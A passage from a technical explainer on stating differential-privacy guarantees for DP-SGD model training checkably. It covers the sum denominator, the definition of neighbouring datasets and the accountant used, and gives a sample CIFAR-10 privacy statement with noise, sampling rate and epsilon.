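- What it divided the noisy sum by, and whether that number was fixed in advance.
- Which datasets count as neighbours, and whether a "record" is one image or everything from one person.
- Which accountant and software versions produced ε, and whether ε includes the tuning runs.

For the CIFAR-10 example, a checkable statement would read: "We trained on 50,000 images with σ = 3 for 2,500 steps, using Poisson sampling at a fixed rate of 0.082 with no limit on batch size. We clipped each image's gradient and divided each noisy sum by the constant 4,096. Neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing one image. The bell-curve approximation gives ε ≈ 6.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵, excluding any privacy loss from tuning." For a published guarantee, the developer should replace that approximation with the upper bound from a named accountant.
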